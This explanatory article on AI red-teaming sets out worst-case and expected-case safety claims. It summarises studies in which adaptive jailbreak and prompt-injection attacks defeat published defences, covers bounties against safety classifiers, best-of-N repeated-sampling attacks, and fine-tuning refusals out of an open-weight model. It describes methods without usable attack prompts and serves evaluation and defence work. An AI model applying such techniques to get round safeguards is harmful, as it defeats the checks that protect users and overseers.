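# Worst-case guarantees and expected-case claims in adversarial evaluation of AI systems

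## What do worst-case and expected-case claims say?

In adversarial evaluation, people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail. For AI systems, this is usually called red-teaming. The term comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams", and it reached AI through computer security, where friendly attackers try to break into a network before hostile ones do. In 2025, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described a typical exercise in which testers learn what a model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly with different strategies to draw that behaviour out. The developer builds the system, the red team attacks it, and the evaluator judges from the results whether it is safe, though one company may fill all three roles.

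Several organisations often take part in evaluating a model. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tested the safeguards internally, ran a bug bounty (a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws), and brought in external testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic relied on the test results to decide on the release. Three days after the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. The government responded by imposing export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for every user until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who had built on the model lost access for more than two weeks.

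The parties disagreed about how bad the failure was. The Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic classed this as a minor jailbreak (a jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) because weaker models could do the same and because its filters deliberately block some harmless requests as a safety margin. Its scheme ranks narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, as worse, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours, as the worst. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the exact severity remained contested.

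An evaluator therefore has to define failure before any measured failure rate means much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the criterion for failure from the judge that applies it, which may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another AI model. When real failures are rare, the judge's errors can outnumber them. Suppose a system fails in 0.23% of attempts, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but also flags 1% of the harmless replies. The measured failure rate will then be about 1.2%, five times the true rate.

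### The attack set and the two risks

Let A be the attack set: the attacks, attacker resources and conditions that a safety claim covers. One member of A might be a single question from a curious user, another a week of attempts by an expert who knows how the filter works. For each attack a in A, let r(a) be the probability that the system fails when it meets that attack. Then:

- worst-case risk = sup r(a), taken over every a in A
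- expected risk = the average of r(a) when a is drawn from a probability distribution D

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no r(a) exceeds. For a finite list of attacks, it is the largest r(a). D specifies how often each attack occurs. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so expected risk is never above worst-case risk on the same attack set. The two are equal only when D puts all its weight on attacks that reach the maximum.

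A worst-case figure is meaningless unless A is specified. Adding attacks to A never lowers the worst-case risk, and for current models a broad enough A raises it a lot. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Anthropic thought it probably couldn't prevent them completely in Fable 5, so it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. That is still a worst-case aim, but for a smaller attack set that limits the attacker's time and money. AISI also found that experts needed more time than before to break certain models, which is progress on the smaller set even though the larger one still contains a successful attack.

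Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives one precise version of A, the perturbation space, which contains all rewritings of a test question that keep its meaning and lie within a stated distance of the original. Researchers have standard measures of that distance for image classifiers. A is harder to specify for language models, because an attacker can rephrase a request, hide an instruction in a document, or steer a conversation step by step towards forbidden content.

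Expected risk depends on D in the same way. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) supposes that all of a system's failures lie in one region of possible inputs, which test prompts almost never enter and real users' inputs nearly always do. The test finds no failures, yet the system fails constantly in use. A clean result on the test distribution therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless the evaluator adds a defensible assumption linking the two distributions.

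### An example with three kinds of attack

Imagine a system that faces only three kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Share of all attacks | Failure probability | Contribution to expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| Second | 9.9% | 1% | 0.099% |
| Third | 0.1% | 40% | 0.040% |

Expected risk is the sum of the last column, about 0.23%. Worst-case risk is 40%.

Suppose a tester never thinks of the third kind. The worst rate she finds is 1%, one-fortieth of the true worst case. But if she samples the other two kinds in their true proportions, her average is 0.19%, which is close to the true average. So a test can provide decent evidence about expected risk while providing almost none about the worst case.

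Her average also holds only while attackers behave as they do now. If more attackers learn of the third kind of attack and its share grows from 0.1% to 10%, expected risk rises about eighteenfold, to 4.2%, even though the system hasn't changed. If every attacker switches to it, expected risk rises to 40%, which was the worst-case risk from the start.

Even that 40% depends on A giving each attacker only one try, so a claim like this is incomplete without the number of tries. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, K tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a hundred tries, the second kind of attack succeeds 63% of the time and the third almost always. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per try, which has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

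### Probability inside a worst-case claim

A worst-case claim can still involve probability. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail on one try and succeed on the next, and r(a) averages over that randomness. A worst-case claim keeps this average but does not average over attacks. An example is "Whatever attack in A you choose, the system fails with probability at most 1%." Similarly, engineers in commercial aviation must keep the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour.

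The bound may also concern expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it does. This can change which attack is the worst. Suppose that in the example a failure under the second kind of attack does 100 units of harm and one under the third kind does 1 unit. The second kind then has an expected loss of 1 unit per attempt and the third has 0.4, so the third is no longer the worst, despite its 40% success rate.

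### Four statements that people confuse

The strongest claim an evaluator can hope to make is a proved upper bound, which is a theorem that r(a) stays below some number for every a in A. It covers even attacks nobody has tried, provided they belong to A and the theorem's assumptions hold for the real system. The bound may be loose, though. A proof that the example system fails at most 70% of the time would be correct but a poor guide to the true figure of 40%.

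A game theorist might instead report the minimax value of a game in which the developer chooses a defence, or randomises among several, and the attacker then responds. This value is the lowest worst-case risk the developer can secure. Suppose it is 15%. The system now running could still have a higher worst-case risk, because its developer may not have chosen the best defence in the model. The figure also applies to the real world only as far as the model includes the attacker's real options.

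Most published figures are average rates in a test, which are neither worst-case nor expected-case claims. The usual one is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the harmful result. SC Media, a security trade publication, reported on a test of Fable 5 in which an automated red team tried to complete offensive hacking tasks over 400 turns and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, against 56.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the newer safeguards held up better on those tasks. But D here is the test's own mix of tasks, which Anthropic described as mostly simple and unrepresentative of real use. Some of the tasks amounted to encrypting files on a remote server.

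A claim of "no attack found in N hours" reports the result of a search. The Fable 5 bug bounty, for example, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on specific tasks, SC Media reported. Any attack the search finds sets a lower limit on worst-case risk. If a tester measures an attack that works 1% of the time, the worst case is at least about 1%. Finding no attack sets no upper limit, unless someone can say how likely the searchers were to find one if one existed. CSET likewise says that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

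Hours are only a rough measure of a search. Stanford AIMS Lab compares two exercises that each total fifty hours. In one, fifty testers spend an hour each across many categories of attack, and in the other, five experts spend ten hours each on a single category. The testers might well miss an attack that takes a day to build, and the experts will miss everything outside their category. In the Fable 5 tests, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial window, while a thousand hours of the bounty had not produced one.

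### Types and priors

An evaluator who wants to state D has to form beliefs about attackers she cannot observe. Game theorists have terms for this situation, which a used car sale can illustrate. The seller has driven the car for years and knows whether the gearbox is sound, but the buyer doesn't. What he knows and she doesn't is his private information. His type is the content of that information, so he is either the seller of a sound car or the seller of a faulty one. Before she sees any evidence about this car, the buyer thinks that one in five cars of that model has a faulty gearbox. Her prior is therefore 80% sound and 20% faulty.

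The buyer and seller have a common prior if both started from the same figures, 80 and 20, both know this, and any difference between them now comes only from what each has observed since. If one starts from one half and the other from one in twenty, and neither has evidence that would explain the difference to the other, they have no common prior.

Suppose a sound car is worth $5,000 to the buyer and a faulty one $2,000. If her prior is that 20% of cars are faulty, a car is worth $4,400 to her on average; if it is 50%, $3,500. If she offers $2,000, she cannot lose money on either type, and she needs no prior to know this, but the owner of a sound car will refuse. Some owners who know their cars are sound will also refuse $4,400. So even if 20% of all cars are faulty, the share will be higher among those she can buy at that price, and they will be worth less than $4,400 to her on average.

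In AI evaluation, an attacker's type may be their goal or skill, and an AI system's type may be its aims. A developer may know about weaknesses that it has not disclosed to the evaluator. To estimate expected risk, the evaluator needs a prior over the types and a prediction of what each type would do.

### When one failure is enough

Suppose a million attacks reach the system in the example. It fails about 2,290 times, and about 400 of those failures come from the third kind of attack. If a failure is a rude or mistaken reply, the developer can read the complaints, spot the pattern and retrain the model, and the damage until then is modest. The total over a long period is what matters, and an average tracks that total. A wrong guess about D also does little harm, because the developer can see from the failures where the guess was wrong.

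Suppose that a single successful attempt of the third kind causes irreversible harm. The million attempts include a thousand of this kind. If they are independent, the system has only a 0.6% chance of withstanding the first ten, and anything the developer learns from the failure comes too late to prevent the harm.

Expected-case reasoning can account for this if it weighs failures by the harm they do. If a failure under the third kind of attack does a million times as much harm as any other, it makes up practically the whole expected loss. But the expected loss is then proportional to the third kind's 0.1% share of attacks, so an evaluator who has that share wrong by a factor of ten has the total wrong by a factor of ten. She also probably has the least data on this share, and she cannot wait for experience to correct her estimate. The worst-case figure does not depend on the share, but it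 gives an attack that nobody will ever attempt the same weight as one that happens every day.

Developers typically train models for good average performance. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that this can leave the probability of rare, very harmful events largely uncontrolled. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a 99.9% success rate, excellent in most of AI research, may be inadequate where the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. He also argues that a safety claim needs more evidence the more severe and irreversible the failures it rules out. He takes this principle from fields such as aviation but does not adopt aviation's one-in-a-billion target, because AI lacks a comparable record of past failures, a settled list of ways to fail, and stable conditions of use.

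Kaur quantifies the same principle. Suppose a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. She should approve it only if the evidence raises the odds that it is safe to at least 100 to 1. If an unsafe model causes harm in 1% of trials and a safe one in 0.5%, 915 independent trials without harm are enough. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, she needs about 92,000.

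## What does a red-team exercise show about the worst case?

Kaur's calculation requires trials that resemble real use. A red team instead drops the attacks that fail, refines the ones that nearly succeed, and may end up with one that no ordinary user would type. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how often a system fails in daily use, but a single successful attack is solid evidence about the worst case.

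If an attack in the attack set A works 30% of the time, worst-case risk is at least 30%, no matter how the team found the attack or how many others failed first. The evaluator still has to measure that rate carefully, since thirty successes in a hundred tries are compatible with a true probability from about 22% to 40%. If the team tried a thousand attacks and reports the best score, that score is also partly due to luck, so the team should test the winning attack again on new tries before quoting a figure.

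### What a clean result assumes

A search that finds nothing sets an upper limit only if someone can say how good the search was. The evaluator has to assume something of this form:

*If some attack in A succeeded with probability above t, this search would have found such an attack with probability at least q.*

Suppose a red-team search has at least a 95% chance of catching any system whose worst-case risk is above 10%. Such a system would pass at most one time in twenty, so a clean result is good evidence that the risk is no higher than 10%. If the search is only sure to have a 20% chance of catching it, the system could pass four times in five. Developers publish hours, attempts and numbers of participants, but nobody can calculate the chance of detection from those alone.

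To estimate the probability that a dangerous attack exists, the evaluator needs a prior as well as q, the probability that the search would find such an attack if there were one. If she starts out 90% sure that one exists and q is 80%, a search that finds nothing only lowers her estimate to 64%. If she starts at 50%, the same result lowers it to 17%. For universal jailbreaks, the higher prior seems more reasonable, because AISI has found one in every system it tested.

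She could estimate q by giving the team a system with weaknesses that someone else knows about and counting how many it finds. A cruder check is to use a second team. If it succeeds where the first failed, the first search was not good enough to support a bound. The estimate should also come from people who search as hard as a real attacker would, and a team paid by the developer may not search that hard.

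### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which is called a static test. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) used adaptive attacks on twelve defences, most of which had been published with attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI system will read while working for someone else.

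There were four kinds of defence. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the model's prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a static test, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

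For seven of the defences, the researchers ran a static attack and an adaptive one on the same office tasks, with the same underlying models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
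| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, even with no defence. A developer who tested a new defence on that model with that attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the defence. On Gemini, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the system completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without any defence. Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attacker. On Llama 3.3, it raised the success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%.

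The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans because it pools everyone's attempts but counts only one run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Pooling is still the right method for a worst-case claim, because one successful attacker is enough to break the system.

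These results show that the defences were less safe than the near-zero figures suggested, but they don't show that every possible defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading any untrusted text, because the attack could not succeed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and accepted that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. Their experiments don't contradict that claim about filters, because it covers a smaller set of attacks.

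Tests in 2026 found the same gap, though it was not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on static tests, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. These rates are lower than those from October 2025, but the models and attackers differed, so the drop is not evidence that the defences have improved.

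One kind of defence, a filter written in ordinary program code, has survived so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an automated attacker, which made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The filter, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. This result is encouraging for protecting secrets, but a program can look for a known password much more easily than it can recognise dangerous advice. The 15,000 attempts also came from one attacking program, so they count as a single search with an unknown q.

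*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) suggests that the defences that last depend on something the attacker can't easily change, such as a record of where a piece of text came from. Some newer defences follow this idea by checking an AI agent's actions against fixed rules. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) set out a protocol for attacking these defences and noted that nobody yet knew whether they would withstand a strong adaptive attacker. For agents that browse the web, adaptive tests were still rare in November. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) ran some, refining the attacks separately for each defence, but left out attackers who alter individual pixels or control the user's browser. Passing these tests would therefore show only that a defence withstood that narrower set of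 attacks.

### Measuring effort instead of rate

Some exercises report how much work it took to break a system. Anthropic has done this for its Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that read prompts and replies and block material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a bounty on a prototype and then a public challenge on an improved version, which refused fewer harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four later set-ups. In those tests, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and as universal if it gets them for all eight.

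| System tested | Effort | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (two months, reported February 2025) | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | not reported | 0 |
| Public challenge (3–10 February 2025) | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | not reported | 1 |
| Input and output filters | 695,000 queries | 13 | 4 |
| Filter that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1 |
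| Two-stage filter | 569,000 queries | 5 | 0 in the bounty |
| Production version (reported January 2026) | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours | 1 | 0 |

Luck could explain why the first row shows no universal jailbreak and the second shows one. If people found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, then 3,000 hours would pass without one 44% of the time. The conditions also differed. In the public challenge, an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, feedback a real attacker would not have, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. Even so, nobody cleared all eight questions until the sixth day. Four people then did so, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

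Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found some in the same system, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty's 569,000 queries therefore missed attacks that existed, and an evaluator who had taken the clean result as an upper bound would have been wrong.

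The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, one in 198,000 queries, and the company's researchers called it their most robust system, but the evidence for that ranking is thin. If its true rate were the same as the two-stage filter's, and each query had the same independent chance of success, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in that many queries about 48% of the time. Even if its true rate were the same as that of the older input and output filters, the chance would be about 12%. The developers also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

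In AISI's December 2025 report, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), who works at AISI, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies also describes a single model on which jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single time reported for a model therefore applies to only one category of request.

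More recent figures are also in hours, but an hour of a chip's time is clearly not interchangeable with an hour of an expert's time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours in spring 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent, AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours.

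A break time is also only an upper bound. If AISI breaks a system in six hours, people with AISI's skill and access need at most six hours to find an attack, and others may find one faster. An outsider would probably take longer, because AISI often sees more of the system. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave its testers unreleased prototypes, let them switch off parts of the defence, and showed them the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. But once someone publishes an attack, the next person needs only minutes to copy it. New tools can also shorten the search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

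### OpenAI's worst case for an open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. Refusals offer little protection in such a model, because an attacker can train them away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and measured what it could do.

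The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. Their version of gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 model on every hacking test and on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests; on that one, it scored a point higher. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold either, and the company released it.

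"Worst-case" here means the strongest result the team produced. Like any red-team success, that result is a lower bound on how capable the model can be made. It is a conservative estimate only if OpenAI's best attempt beats that of every attacker in the attack set.

The exercise might have reached the worst case, because OpenAI used its own training methods, which few attackers could match, and assembled data that a novice could not have put together. But Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of it. Their training data was fairly small and left gaps, their software tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. OpenAI also can't recall the model, so someone may apply methods to it in 2027 that nobody had in 2025.

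The number of attempts matters here too. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

The team's second claim is that gpt-oss adds little to what other open models already offer. The comparison behind this claim is more cautious, because the team did not give the rival models the same extra training. It therefore probably understated what they could do and overstated the difference gpt-oss makes. But this caution does not support the first claim, since a model can add little to what its rivals offer and still be dangerous.

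METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. The review did not cover attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for "High" in biology and chemistry but did not disclose them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came.

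### When two success rates can be compared

Suppose a red team's best attack works 40% of the time on one system and 10% on another. Each number is only a lower bound on that system's worst-case attack success rate, so the second system's worst case could still be higher. To rank the systems, the evaluator has to assume that the red team searched about equally well for attacks on both. That assumption is false if the team developed the attack against the first system and only copied it to the second.

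Two attack success rates are also comparable only if they count the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The study counted the first method as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful, but judged the second on a single reply. In another case, the best of 17 methods had a reported success rate of 88% on a Llama 2 model, with about 50 tries per question. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model the original questions 50 times each, without any jailbreak, the rate was 83%. Repetition could therefore explain most of that method's reported success.

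The choice of requests also matters. The same article examines ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities, on which a jailbreak had succeeded more than 80% of the time. Only one of them clearly broke the company's rules, and two clearly did not.

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail 50% of the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, had three models vote on every apparent success. The vote removes false alarms but can't recover successes that the first judge missed. People also sometimes disagree about what counts as a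 jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one.

Differences between attackers can make a defended system look weaker than an undefended one. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded on the same task when PromptGuard protected the model. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to make a system more than twice as easy to attack. More plausibly, the two groups of attackers differed in skill, or one set of submissions contained more repeats, since the contest rewarded people for shortening attacks that already worked.

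### What red-teaming is good for

Red-teaming is still useful because it can disprove a worst-case guarantee. If a developer guarantees that no attack in A succeeds more than 1% of the time, one reproducible attack in A that succeeds 30% of the time refutes the guarantee, and nobody needs to know q or have a prior to show this. Red teams also find kinds of failure that no one had thought to look for, which a developer can fix without calculating a rate.

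Red-teaming can also rank defences, if the attackers put equal effort into each. On Gemini, MELON and PIGuard tied at 0% in the static tests in the table above, but the adaptive attack raised MELON to 89% and PIGuard to 71%. OpenAI made such a comparison in September 2026, when it described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had checked that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer worked, which is a static test, and had also run new rounds of automated attacks. The new attacks are better evidence, because a developer can train a model to resist every jailbreak on an old list without making new ones harder to find.

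Estimates of the time and money an attack takes are relevant to the smaller attack set that Anthropic had in mind for Fable 5, in which attackers have limited amounts of both. Increasing the time required from ten minutes to seven hours will put off many casual attackers, but it offers much less protection against a well-funded group that needs to succeed only once.

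## Can failure rates measured in testing predict rare failures in use?

To estimate how often a system will fail in use, an evaluator has to count failures on requests drawn at random from D, the distribution she expects in use, rather than on requests chosen by a red team. When failures are rare, she will often count none.

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. A higher failure rate would make the result even less likely, so 0.1% is the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate. The rule of three approximates this limit, when no trial fails, as 3 divided by the number of trials. The result is consistent with a system that never fails, but also with one that fails about 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million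 trials with no failures.

Seeing no failures in a test does not show that the risk of failure is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning in medical statistics to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Later authors advised doctors to report an upper limit on the risk of complications that had not yet occurred. AI developers seldom publish enough data to calculate such a limit. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. Public test sets are also small. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and a system that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 12% chance of passing them all.

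### What the limit assumes

The 0.1% limit holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as real use. Test prompts are often not independent, because many are variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If 3,000 prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they provide about as much information as 880 independent prompts. The upper limit then rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

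It can also be unclear what counts as a trial. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company sampled five responses to each prompt. The share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate users would care about, could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 20 in 1,640.

Kaur counts a red team's whole campaign as one trial, because an expert bases each attempt on the results of the last. Applying the rule of three to the 100,000 attempts in the Fable 5 bug bounty would give a meaningless upper limit of 0.003% on the failure rate. A single campaign can still be strong evidence. If a campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a campaign that fails to break the system makes the odds that it is acceptable nine times higher. To get equally strong evidence that a system fails on 0.05% of random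 prompts rather than 0.1%, an evaluator would need to test about 4,400 prompts without a failure.

The assumption about distributions is harder to check. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is unsurprising, since most users aren't attempting attacks. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

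An evaluator can satisfy both assumptions by testing a single prompt repeatedly. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues did this in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), using an exact version of the confidence limit. They saw no harmful replies with the model's randomness set low, and four with it set higher. This method gives a sound upper limit on r(a), the failure probability under attack a, but only for one attack at one randomness setting.

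### Many tries at the same request

Systems with the same average failure rate can also differ in how their failures are spread over requests. For example, if two systems each fail 1% of the time on average, one might have a 1% chance of failing on every request, while the other always fails on a particular 1% of requests and never fails on the rest.

| What the attacker does | First system: success | Second system: success |
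|---|---|---|
| Tries one random request once | 1% | 1% |
| Tries one random request 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| Tries 100 random requests once each | 63% | 63% |

An attacker who wants the answer to one particular question is much more likely to get it from the first system, while one who will accept any harmful answer does equally well against both. An evaluator who tries each request once can't tell the systems apart.

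Real models partly share the first system's weakness. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When each model answered once, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%.

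Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests after 10,000 tries each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge that Angell and colleagues used was presumably better than that, or it would have flagged more than 17.9% of the requests to Olmo. But a false-alarm rate too small to matter in an ordinary test could still account for some of these results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted at least one success on every request, while a second judge, which also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted successes on half of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or irrelevant.

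### Predicting success after more tries

In a best-of-N attack, the attacker makes up to N tries at a request, usually with small random variations, and needs only one to succeed. Testing a model with thousands of tries per request takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer tries.

For any one request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially as the number of tries grows. But the average of that chance across a set of requests often follows a power law, which falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Attacks on easy requests succeed early, and the remaining requests have such low success probabilities that they take a very large number of tries. If a set contains enough of these hard requests, the average falls slowly even though the chance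 for each request shrinks exponentially. Llama 3 8B had no such group of hard requests, and the attack success rate against it rose faster than a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecast. They made 100 tries at each of 159 requests and fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities. The fit gives a number α, which is smaller when more requests are stubborn. The share of requests still unbroken after N tries is then approximately

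share unbroken after 100 tries × (100/N)^α

If 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that 8% will be unbroken after 1,000 tries and about 3% after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues' forecasts for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average across three attack methods, two models and two judges. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request that never succeeded in 100 tries never will. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method predicted 77% success, Feng and colleagues predicted 89%, and the true figure was 93%. They also found that one attack did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries can be wrong for an attacker who keeps trying.

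These forecasts depend on requests about which the evaluator has almost no data. A request that survives 100 tries could have a success probability of zero and never break, or a probability of nearly 3% and almost certainly break within 1,000 tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an attack under which some requests broke on nearly every try and many others never broke in 100. A single Beta curve could not fit both groups, so the model needed a separate group of requests with zero probability, though the data could not show whether their probability really was zero.

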